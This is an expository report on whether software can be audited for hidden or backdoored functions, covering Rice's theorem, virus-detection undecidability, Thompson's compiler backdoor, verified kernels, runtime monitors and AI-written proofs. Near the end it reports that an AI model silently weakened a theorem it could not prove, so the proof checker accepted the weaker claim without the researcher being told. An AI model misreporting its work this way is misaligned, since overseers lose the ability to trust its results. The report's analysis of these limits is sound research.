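On each input, a program either eventually gives an output or runs forever. Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, they either give the same output or both run forever. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes.

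By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, if that property is non-trivial (some programs have it and others lack it). *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states the theorem for the set of all outputs a program can produce. The version about functions is more useful to auditors, because a specification usually defines which output each input should produce.

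The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Let Idle be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that Idle lacks the property. (If Idle has it, use the opposite property instead, since a checker for one is also a checker for the other.) Some program G has the property, because the property is non-trivial. Now take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that does this on input x:

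1. Run A on i and throw away the result.
2. Run G on x and give G's output.

If A halts on i, T always reaches step 2, so it computes the same function as G and has the property. If A runs forever on i, T never reaches step 2, so it computes the same function as Idle and lacks the property. We can write T mechanically and never need to run it, so we could use a checker for the property to decide whether A halts on i. No algorithm decides halting, so no algorithm decides the property.

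For example, suppose the property is "calculates the payroll correctly" and G is a good payroll program. T then runs an irrelevant calculation and, if it ends, runs G. Anyone who could always tell whether T works could always tell whether the irrelevant calculation ends.

If a specification concerns only what a program outputs, having an unintended function is a semantic property. This property is trivial when the specification allows everything, since no program can violate it, or when it demands something impossible, such as a correct answer to every halting question, since every program then fails. For any other specification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has an unintended function.

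Rice remarked that no general method can get any information about a program's set of outputs from the program. He added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Questions outside the theorem

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily tell how long a program is, whether it contains a loop, or whether it compares an input with a 32-bit constant, as Faller's software must have done.

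Rice's theorem also does not apply to what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Such a property is not semantic, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit on a given input. An algorithm can even decide whether a Turing machine halts within a million steps on every input. In that time the machine can reach only about a million squares of its tape, so there are finitely many cases to try.

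Some questions that the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable. Auditors often want to know whether a suspicious line of code can ever run. This isn't a semantic property either, since adding a line that never runs does not change the function the program computes. But if a program simulates a Turing machine and executes the line only when the simulation ends, the line runs exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a line can run would therefore decide the halting problem.

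### A program that always finishes

In the proof of Rice's theorem, T may run forever, but the problem remains even for programs that always finish. Auditors of aircraft controllers therefore still face it, although they would reject any controller that can fail to answer.

Choose any Turing machine M that starts on a blank tape. Also choose an ordinary program that always finishes and does its job correctly, such as one that converts temperatures. Combine them into a program that takes two inputs, a temperature x and a whole number n:

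1. Simulate M for n steps.
2. If M has halted by then, delete the user's files.
3. Otherwise, convert x as the specification requires.

This step-counting program simulates only n steps, so it always finishes, and an auditor can check any single input by running it on an isolated computer. If M halts after exactly k steps, the program deletes files whenever n is k or more. If M never halts, the program converts temperatures correctly for every n. The program is therefore clean on all inputs exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether such programs are clean would solve the halting problem.

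The number n can be an innocent-looking count, such as how many temperatures the program has converted since installation or how many days have passed on the computer's clock.

Rice also considered programs that always halt. Some questions about these programs are decidable. For example, running a program on input 0 shows whether its output for that input is 7. But Rice proved that every non-trivial property of the whole set of outputs remains undecidable, even if the checker is allowed to give wrong answers about programs that don't always halt. His proof again uses a program that simulates another for a limited number of steps and gives a harmless output in the meantime. Simulating n steps needs only a loop of n rounds, so the result also holds for "primitive recursive" functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins. Banning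 open-ended loops from a programming language therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

Unlike the tester of Faller's software, an auditor with the source code of the step-counting program has all the relevant information. The auditor can read both the instruction to delete files and the condition for reaching it, but can't work out, for every M, whether that condition is ever met.

A sensible auditor would reject this program anyway, because a temperature converter has no reason to simulate Turing machines or delete files. That policy is sound, but it means rejecting some programs that would never have done any harm. It is also harder to apply to programs such as operating systems, which have legitimate reasons to run arbitrary calculations and delete files.

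### Finding a function and ruling it out

If the step-counting program deletes files on some input, an auditor can find out by trying every pair of x and n in turn. The same approach works for programs that may run forever, provided the auditor does not get stuck on one input. The auditor runs the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, and will eventually find any forbidden action.

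So the presence of an unintended function is semi-decidable, provided that the auditor can recognise the forbidden behaviour on seeing it and that the behaviour happens at a definite moment. Deleting a file meets the second condition, but never answering does not, because the answer might still come however long the auditor has waited.

The absence of a hidden function is not semi-decidable, meaning that no algorithm can confirm it in every case where it holds. An algorithm that confirmed every case in which the step-counting program is clean would also confirm every case in which M never halts, which is impossible. Rice's paper contains a general version of this asymmetry between presence and absence. An algorithm can confirm that a program outputs a particular number by running the program until the number appears. But if a program that never outputs anything has some non-trivial property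 concerning what programs output, no algorithm can confirm that property in every case where it holds. "Never outputs the forbidden number" is such a property, since a silent program has it.

As a result, no rule can calculate how many tests are enough for every program. Suppose an algorithm could take any step-counting program and compute a number N such that any misbehaviour would show up within the first N inputs. Running the program on those inputs would then settle whether it is clean, which no algorithm can do in general. So for any computable rule, however many tests it requires, some program first misbehaves on a later input.

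Mathematical proof has a similar limit. A computer can check a proof that a program is clean, but any fixed formal system that proves only true statements will lack such a proof for some clean programs. Otherwise, a computer could confirm that any clean program is clean by listing the system's proofs until it found the right one, and no algorithm can do that for every clean program.

### A program that waits for a counterexample

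We can replace the machine M with something more familiar. The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly to 5 gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. It would be false if some number led to a loop that doesn't include 1, or to a sequence that goes on forever without repeating.

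Suppose the temperature converter plays this game before answering. For each starting number from 2 up to n, it plays n rounds. If a sequence returns to its starting number without passing through 1, the program deletes the user's files. An auditor can understand all of this code, which is perhaps a dozen lines. But to certify that the program never deletes the files, the auditor has to know that no other loop exists, which is part of what the conjecture claims.

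According to ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics produced with AI agents, the full conjecture was still open in autumn 2026. The site also presents a partial result, not yet fully reviewed, that for large enough X, at least a fixed fraction of the numbers below X reach 1 quickly. A number that reaches 1 can't belong to another loop, so this result would rule out many starting numbers, but a single loop among the rest would still trigger the program.

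An open problem is different from an undecidable one, and someone may find out tomorrow whether this particular program is clean.

The Riemann hypothesis is an example of how such a case can be settled. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of whole numbers. A program could therefore search for a number that violates the inequality and misbehave only if it finds one. For more than a century and a half, no auditor could have cleared that program. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical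 library confirmed that the proof was valid.

An auditor who accepts this result can now clear the program after checking that its code searches for violations of the inequality. No amount of testing could have cleared it. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone will ever understand the proof, and Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of it. This matters less to the auditor than to mathematicians, because the auditor only needs to know that the proof is correct.

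### Cohen's contradictory virus

Fred Cohen applied undecidability to malicious software. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) argues that no program can precisely distinguish viruses from other programs by examining their code. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) repeats the argument and describes experiments with real viruses. In each of five attacks on a Unix system, his virus gained all system rights in under an hour.

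The argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If a perfect virus detector D existed, someone could write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. If D classifies the program as a virus, it infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect virus detector can exist.

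Cohen's argument has a small gap, because D might itself be a virus. In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur credit Franz Steinparz with noticing this. If D is a virus, any program that runs it spreads an infection, so D can answer "yes" and be right. Cohen's argument therefore rules out only perfect detectors that are not viruses. Cohen later gave a more formal proof by reduction from the halting problem.

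A more natural objection is that Cohen's program is contrived. It exists only to make the detector give a wrong answer, so people who deal with real viruses have no reason to care about it. Its author also needs a copy of the detector to put inside it, and a defender could keep the detector on a private server or refuse any program that contains it.

The step-counting program answers much of this objection, because it contains no detector and never refers to itself. Viruses allow an even simpler construction. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, takes an arbitrary program P and adds an instruction to infect a file after P ends. If P doesn't infect anything itself, the combined program is a virus exactly when P halts. To deal with a P that does infect files, Evans redirects everything P writes to a temporary copy of the file system and destroys the copy afterwards. A perfect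 virus detector would then decide halting. (Evans's printed formula has a stray "not" that reverses the answer, but the argument is sound.)

Self-reference still plays a part, because the proof of the halting theorem relies on it. The standard way to find a program that defeats a given detector is still to build one from the detector itself. But a defender can't fix the detector by listing exceptions, because any detector that always answers is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding the correct answers for those programs would make it perfect, which is impossible. The Collatz program has nothing to do with detectors, so keeping the detector secret doesn't make it any easier to judge.

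Cohen used a similar trick to show that no algorithm can always tell whether two versions of a program are equivalent. Each version runs the supposed algorithm on the pair. If the answer is "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If the answer is "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. This matters to an auditor who wants to compare a delivered program with a trusted one. The proof doesn't need self-reference here either, because the step-counting program is equivalent to a plain temperature converter that ignores n exactly when M never halts.

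Cohen thought that watching a program's behaviour would not help either. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, but it infects only when it gets particular inputs. Recognising those inputs in advance would require recognising a virus from its text. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a detector that observes behaviour and blocks known malicious actions could not be perfect, if someone could define those actions precisely. The two claims are compatible because Cohen's argument is about predicting whether an input will lead to an infection, while a monitor only has to recognise a forbidden action when the program attempts it.

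### A virus that no detector fits

Cohen believed that any particular virus could be detected by some method. His own example virus begins with the line 1234567, and a scanner can look for that line. He even wrote that every infection can be detected.

Cohen's claim is true for a virus with one fixed text, since a scanner can compare programs with a stored copy. But many viruses are polymorphic, meaning they change their code as they spread. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains how David Chess and Steve White proved in 2000 that the claim fails for these viruses. Chess and White treat a virus as a family of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others.

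Every member of their virus contains a replaceable subroutine that returns "true" or "false" for any program. The member first applies the subroutine to itself. If the result is "true", the member stops, and if it is "false", the member writes a random new subroutine into its copy and spreads. In the simplest member, the subroutine always returns "false".

Suppose someone writes a detector C for this virus. Since the new subroutines are random, one possible program has C as its subroutine. If C flags this program as an instance of the virus, the program stops without spreading, so it is not an instance and C has raised a false alarm. If C does not flag it, the program spreads, and C has missed an instance.

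Cohen showed that every detector gets some virus wrong. Chess and White found a single virus that every detector gets wrong, even when the defender has a sample and has analysed it completely. Selçuk and colleagues add that this holds under a looser standard, which lets a detector for this virus give any answer about programs infected with other viruses.

Chess and White rule out a detector with no misses and no false alarms, but this has limited practical effect. A scanner could flag every program that has the general shape of this virus, whatever its subroutine is. It would catch every version of the virus, and its false alarms would be programs that contain a virus's code but never use it, which few users would mind losing.

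### Templates, packed code and triggers

Selçuk and colleagues review three further undecidability results about malware, which cover more specific tasks than finding viruses.

Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues studied detectors that look for "templates", descriptions of malicious behaviour such as decrypting hidden code in a loop or sending mass emails. Matching by behaviour is meant to defeat attackers who disguise a program by reordering its instructions or adding useless ones. But whether an arbitrary program contains the behaviour in a template is undecidable, so the difficulty remains even when the analyst knows exactly what to look for. Their tool therefore returns only "yes" or "don't know". It recognised all seven variants of each of two email worms, Netsky and Bagle, but missed a third worm, Sober, because the prototype could not handle some calls to a Visual Basic library.

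Paul Royal and colleagues considered packed programs, which store their harmful part as data, often encrypted, and turn it into code only while running. They proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will do this. Even with the complete file, an auditor therefore has no general method for telling whether the instructions in it are all the instructions that will run.

The result closest to this report's subject concerns malware that waits for a trigger, such as a date or a command from the network. David Brumley and colleagues argued that deciding whether a program contains trigger-based behaviour is undecidable, because the trigger condition can be any calculation. They wrote that a tool for finding all such behaviour "reduces to the halting problem", but proving undecidability requires reducing the halting problem to trigger detection. The step-counting program provides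 this reduction, because its trigger is a large enough n, which exists exactly when M halts.

Brumley and colleagues also built MineSweeper, a tool that explores different paths through a program. It writes the condition for taking each path as a formula, and a solver then looks for an input that satisfies it. MineSweeper found both the trigger and the behaviour in every piece of real malware they tried, taking between 2 and 28 minutes for each. The attackers behind these samples wanted to hide something from users and ordinary scanners, so they had less reason to make the trigger condition mathematically difficult. The tool's success is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform against an opponent who expects this kind of analysis.

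All these problems become decidable if the malware has only limited time or memory, but they can remain hard. Selçuk and colleagues report that Spinellis proved that a version of Cohen's problem for viruses of limited length is NP-complete, and that detecting packed code within a time limit is also NP-complete. A method may still be fast on most of the programs an analyst meets. The step-counting program is easy to check if its counter stays small. Suppose n counts the temperatures converted, and the device will be scrapped before it has converted ten million. The auditor can then simulate M for ten million steps, which takes a modern computer very little time, and find out whether the program will delete any files during its working life.

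## What can still be proved about a program

Rice's theorem implies that every checker that always gives an answer is wrong about some program, but not that every checker is wrong about the same program. This matters because an auditor usually has one program to clear and can choose a method that suits it. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints 7 and stops has no hidden function. If a program has no hidden function but this can't be proved in one formal system, it can still be provable in a stronger system, though the auditor needs good reason to believe the stronger system's axioms.

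Evans argues that perfect virus detection is impossible, then recommends redefining the problem and looking for solutions that work well in practice. Several such solutions exist, but each has drawbacks.

### Refusing some clean programs

A checker can be sound and always finish if its users let it refuse some clean programs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a crude example. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, but an algorithm can check whether a program stops within 100 steps and accept only those that do. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it also refuses every good program that takes longer than 100 steps.

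Abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, can be much less wasteful. An analyser works through the program using descriptions of values, such as "between 0 and 10", in place of the values themselves. Take this program:

1. Read a whole number n from 0 to 10.
2. Set m to n × n + 1.
3. If m is 0, delete the user's files.

The product of two numbers between 0 and 10 lies between 0 and 100, so m lies between 1 and 101. That range does not include 0, so the program never deletes anything. The analyser checks all eleven inputs in one pass, and it would take no longer to check eleven billion.

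If the program accepts any n from −10 to 10, it is still clean, because a square is never negative. But the analyser tracks only a range for n, so it treats n × n as the product of any two numbers in that range. The lowest such product is −10 × 10 = −100, so the analyser calculates that m lies between −99 and 101. Because that range includes 0, the analyser rejects the program even though it is clean.

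The analyser's range always contains every value that can occur, so it never passes a bad program. But the range sometimes also contains values that can't occur, which can lead the analyser to reject a clean program. A programmer could add a rule that squares are never negative, but the analyser would still reject a program that uses n × (n + 1) + 1, which is also never 0 when n is a whole number. No matter how many rules the programmer adds, the analyser will still reject some clean programs, because a sound analyser that always finished and rejected none would contradict Rice's theorem.

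Loops need an extra step. Suppose a program counts the characters in a file, starting at 0 and adding 1 in each round. The analyser gets the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on, and would never finish if it followed them all. So after a few rounds it tries the range "0 or more" and checks that it holds. Adding 1 to a number that is 0 or more gives another such number, so the range holds for any number of rounds, provided that the counter can't overflow. Wisdom Software's analysts had to choose a number of rounds and could miss what happened in the next one. This method covers every round, but it discards any upper limit on the count, so it may reject later code that is safe only for short files.

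Type checkers, including the one in the Java virtual machine, are a familiar example of sound but incomplete analysis. They reject a program that treats text as a number, even if the line that does so could never run. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the line, but an auditor who has only a supplier's finished program can't rewrite it.

### Languages that leave less room

Cedar's analysis can be both sound and complete because the language is so limited. Banning open-ended loops is not enough to make such an analysis possible, as the step-counting program showed, and for programs that handle whole numbers of any size, even banning all loops may not be enough.

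Suppose such a program has no loops and can only add, subtract, compare, and multiply by fixed numbers. A tool can then translate "some input leads to a deletion" into a formula of a kind that Mojżesz Presburger proved decidable in 1929. If the program can also multiply two variables, the question becomes undecidable. A one-line program can delete files whenever its inputs solve a given equation, so checking whether it ever deletes files means determining whether the equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every equation built from sums and products, whether it has a whole-number solution.

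For example, a program might delete files if its inputs are whole numbers x, y and z such that x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. For decades nobody knew whether any such numbers existed. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three, each with 17 digits, so this program does have a trigger. No plausible amount of testing would have found it.

If a language doesn't let programmers multiply one variable by another, the auditor always gets an answer, though in the worst case the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The larger drawback is how much programmers can't write in such a language.

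### The objection that real computers are finite

As the earlier answer to this objection explained, halting is decidable for a computer with limited memory, but waiting for a program to stop or repeat a state can take too long. This is true even with one kilobyte of memory, which has 8,192 bits and therefore 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466.

An auditor can detect repetition without storing all these states by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and watching for a moment after the start when both are in the same state. This happens only if the program is repeating itself. The difficulty is the time the check can take. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36.

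A program with too many states to check one by one can still be easy to check by reading its code. For example, a program could count from 0 to the largest number that fits in a kilobyte and then delete the user's files. No one could run it to the end, but anyone who reads it knows what it would do and that it will never reach the deletion.

Still, no method is fast for every program, and a scaled-down version of the halting proof shows why. Suppose a checker H can determine whether any program, given its own text, stops within a trillion steps, and H always finishes within half a trillion. We can then write a program Q that runs H on its input and does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about Q when Q is given its own text. If H predicts that Q will stop in time, Q loops forever. If H predicts that it won't, Q stops after little more than half a trillion steps, well within the limit.

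For finite machines, the result weakens from "no algorithm exists" to "no algorithm is always much faster than running the program". This difference matters in mathematics but rarely helps an auditor, who has to use some structure in the program either way.

### A proof for one program

An operating system's kernel controls the memory and the processor, so a hidden function there could bypass every other protection. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers have proved, with software that checks each step of the proof, that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. In the notation used earlier, they proved that P(x) is in S(x) for every input x, which is what it means for a program to have no unintended functions.

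Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a single kernel. The people who wrote this proof could use everything they knew about the kernel, though they had no guarantee that they would succeed. The computer only had to check their steps, which it can always do.

Nobody has to guess a trigger when software has a proof of this kind, known as a functional-correctness proof. Suppose a developer added Faller's debug mode to software with such a proof. The specification requires the safety functions to work after every sequence of inputs, but they would now stop working after the software received one particular number. Even if nobody had thought of that number, the old proof would fail and it would be impossible to write a new one.

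*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* applies the same reasoning to attacks that insert new code into a running program. In one example, an internet service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every output be positive. An attacker who could run code of their choice on the service could make it return 0, which the specification forbids. A proof that the service meets even this weak specification therefore rules out all such attacks, including those nobody has invented yet.

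This argument works only when the attacker can choose the code freely. A backdoor that does one fixed thing can satisfy a weak specification. For example, a service that answers 7 to every request after receiving a secret number still meets a specification that requires only positive outputs. To exclude this backdoor, the specification has to state the correct sum for each request. Proofs that a program never crashes or overruns its memory are valuable, but they also don't exclude a debug mode that runs without these errors. The proofs for seL4 cover its specified behavior and, according to the seL4 website, also imply the absence of buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common errors.

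The developers list what they had to take for granted in *What the Proofs Assume*. The main items are:

- about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel;
- about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up;
- the hardware, including the handling of its caches;
- devices that can write to memory directly, which could overwrite the kernel;
- the absence of leaks through timing, which matters only for the proof that secrets stay secret.

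They also assume that logic is consistent and that the proof software checked this proof correctly, though they consider errors in either much less likely. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies. The proof therefore also doesn't cover an attacker who can flip a bit on purpose, like the one in Dullien's password server example.

Some of these gaps may close. Sison, a researcher at UNSW Sydney, describes work on proving that seL4 prevents certain timing leaks, which relies on a new contract about what the hardware does. He also points to a gap between the specification and the people who use it, because what a developer would expect from reading seL4's manual isn't quite what anyone has proved. The proof would not rule out an unwelcome behaviour that fits the specification.

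The main drawback of such proofs is the labour they require. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) gives 22 person-years for seL4, and 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of proof for CompCert, a verified C compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives only about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines for CompCert, perhaps because it counts an earlier version. For CertiKOS, another verified kernel, *PROMISE* (2026) reports nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code.

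### From the audited source to the running program

Before a processor can run C code, a compiler must translate it into a binary, a string of machine instructions. The compiler can add things that aren't in the C code. *seL4*, the original paper on the kernel, assumed that the compiler was correct.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how a compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. Suppose someone changes a C compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the binary. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this change, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. The infected binary then turns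 clean compiler source into another infected binary, so an auditor can read every line of source for the login program and the compiler without finding the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler replied with diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler from a different origin. Let A be the suspect compiler binary, which its makers say they produced by having the compiler compile its own source code, s.

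1. Compile s with the second compiler. Call the result B.
2. Compile s with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B will differ internally because different compilers translated them. But if the second compiler translated s correctly, B behaves as s prescribes. When B compiles s, the result, C, should therefore be exactly the binary that an uncompromised compiler would have produced from s. If C and A are identical, A contains nothing that isn't in s.

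The second compiler may have bugs and even backdoors, as long as they don't affect its translation of s. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way to escape detection. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. For example, if it puts the current time into each binary, C and A will differ even though nothing is wrong. Wheeler showed the method was practical by applying it to real compilers, including GNU's C compiler.

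Wheeler compares bits, not behaviour, so his method isn't ruled out by Cohen's result that no algorithm can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. A match means that the source code s is worth auditing, not that it is clean.

On some types of processor, an automatic tool now proves that seL4's binary matches its C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

Proof checkers are programs too, and their users also rely on independent versions. The small core of Lean that checks proofs has been written in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, according to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times.

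### Making the supplier bring the proof

An auditor who receives a finished program from a stranger is unlikely to be able to prove much about it. The supplier is better placed to do so because they wrote it. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997, the recipient states a policy and the supplier sends a program with a proof that it complies. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that the program then needs no monitoring while it runs.

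In the character-counting program, the hard part for an analyser was guessing "0 or more". A supplier can write this fact next to the loop. The checker then only has to confirm that it is true at the start, that each round of the loop keeps it true, and that it is enough to show that the program satisfies the policy. The checker can do this without a search and without running the program.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler, because the proof can be about the binary itself. If someone tampers with the program on the way and the proof is still valid for the altered version, that version also complies with the policy.

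Suppliers originally had to write these proofs by hand. Schneider notes that for some policies a compiler can produce them automatically from programs in type-safe languages, which prevent a program from treating one kind of data as another. This is much easier than proving full functional correctness, but it guarantees less.

A supplier of the step-counting program would have to prove that machine M never halts. If M never halts but nobody can prove it, the recipient refuses a clean program. This seems fair, since the supplier chose to include M. The arrangement depends on suppliers who are willing to write proofs and a recipient who knows which policy to ask for.

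### Stopping a program as it runs

The recipient can also run the program without knowing whether it is clean, and stop it when it is about to do something forbidden. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a disk whose first 512 cells hold the code that starts the computer. No algorithm can always determine in advance whether a program will ever write to those cells, but a monitor can check each step before it happens and intervene if the step would write to one of them.

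Schneider worked out which policies this method can enforce. The monitor can observe only what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, not what it might do later or might have done with other inputs. So whether a run is allowed must depend on that run alone, and every forbidden run must break the policy at a definite step, in a way that no later step can undo. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, a term unrelated to the safety problem for access rights.

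One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

Three other policies show where the method ends:

- "Every user eventually gets access" can't be enforced this way, because however long a user has waited, access may still come.
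- "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can stop the program and not the clock.
- "The program's messages reveal nothing about the file" depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

A monitor can prevent the leak in the last case by enforcing the stricter rule against sending anything after reading the file. But this also stops programs whose messages have nothing to do with the file. The rule also blocks only the ways of sending a message that are on its list, and Schneider warns that some ways may be buried deep in the system.

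Hamlen and colleagues show that if the monitor must also be able to compute its verdict on any finite run, the policies that meet Schneider's conditions are exactly those for which an algorithm can confirm every violation. This matches the earlier finding that the presence of an unintended function is semi-decidable if the function shows itself at a definite, recognisable moment. Hamlen and colleagues add that this class is an upper limit, since it includes some policies that no real monitor can enforce.

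Changing a program before running it can enforce some policies that checking or monitoring it can't. Suppose a folder contains a file whose existence is secret, and the policy is that a program must behave as if the file weren't there. Whether an arbitrary program complies is undecidable, and a monitor can't enforce the policy because it would have to compare the actual run with one in which the file didn't exist. But the recipient can edit the program so that every listing of the folder leaves out the secret file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and doesn't change its behavior if it would have ignored the file anyway.

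Neither method establishes whether the program has a hidden function. A monitor on the step-counting program would block the deletion if the program attempted it, but otherwise the auditor would learn nothing. Because the monitor intervenes late, it may also have to undo half-finished work, and in an aircraft or a chemical plant, stopping the controller may be as dangerous as letting it act.

### Proofs written by AI

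Proving functional correctness mainly takes labour, so people might ask for such proofs more often if they required less human work. In 2026 several groups reported that AI models could do much of that work.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs that terminate. Human experts had spent several months on a closely related stage, and the model used their 5,294-line proof as a template. Its proof was 7,783 lines long and took about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided the model in ordinary language and corrected two proof commands by hand. She didn't record her hours, so the saving in human effort is unknown. The template seems to have mattered, because the model had earlier stalled when she asked it to complete an abandoned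 partial proof.

The model also weakened a claim without telling her, which should worry an auditor. When it got stuck on a claim about programs that run forever, it removed the difficult part and proved what was left. The proof checker accepted this because it was a correct proof of the weaker claim. The change was discovered only later, when the model's result was needed to prove the final theorem.

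Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) guarded against this in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* with a system that rejects any attempt that drops or alters the statement, or that assumes what it should prove. They removed the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) from Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Claude Opus 4.7 proved all of them again in about 380 hours of model time, 79% on the first attempt. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries.

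The model could have recalled some of these proofs, since the original Iris proofs are public, although Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. The model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, which was a better test. But people had already written all these statements and broken the large theorems into pieces that took the model about five minutes each on average. Deciding which pieces to prove is a large part of verifying a new program.

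In other projects, agents wrote the program as well as the proof. The developers of F\*, a programming language with built-in proofs, report in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* that agents built a verified memory manager for the language OCaml, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof.

There are few estimates of the cost in money. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, based on another system's average of $12.60 per problem. Nobody has tried it, and seL4's goals may be harder than the average benchmark problem. If a person-year costs $200,000, the original 22 person-years would come to $4.4 million, but they also included working out what the goals should be.

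*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on agents that wrote and verified security software, including encryption and a chat client. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims, and Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than for comparable verification by hand. The agents proved full functional correctness only for selected parts of the software. For the rest, they proved that it is free of run-time errors, which by itself would not rule out a backdoor.

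As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining difficulty lies in the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes the bottleneck as shifting to translating informal intentions into formal statements. A verifier may certify a wrong program if the statement is too weak, or reject a correct one if it is too strong. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that AI companies and start-ups hope to verify much of the world's software in Lean, but that someone must first specify how each application should behave.

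AI can also write specifications, but checking them is harder than checking proofs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, found errors both in the reference specifications and in those that Claude wrote. Most of Claude's errors were in meaning, most often a missing constraint. For an auditor this is the worst kind of error, because a program with a hidden function could still be proved to meet the specification. Testing a specification on examples can also be difficult. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), showing that a specification gives the right verdict on a single test case can require a hard proof.

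The bottleneck is therefore moving, at least for programs whose proofs resemble existing ones. Proofs always depended on a specification, but this was easier to overlook when they took so much work to produce. Philipp found that even in his agents' software, the prover could not detect some defects, which had to be handled through human review, trials with other systems, and tests with known answers.

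## What testing can establish

Philipp's agents needed tests to find some defects that their prover could not detect, and most software has no proof. Developers test it by running it on some inputs and comparing the results with the specification. How much they learn depends on how they choose those inputs and on who will choose the inputs once the software is in use.

### Dijkstra's remark

At a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, dates a longer version of the remark to 1972, but that version appears in Dijkstra's August 1969 working paper, *Structured programming*. It is also in his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the second edition of notes he had dated August 1969.

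In the *Notes*, the remark follows from a calculation about hardware. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, or about 18 million billion, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed it to be correct for every pair.

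Dijkstra was describing what testers can learn if they treat the mechanism as a black box, a condition that people who quote him often leave out. He concluded that they should stop treating it that way. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (Dijkstra, 1970), he recommends studying a program's structure until one can show that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

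At the conference, Alan Perlis had just claimed, more optimistically, that well-studied test cases would be enough and that the problem was to find the right ones. His claim is compatible with Dijkstra's remark, as the next two arguments show.

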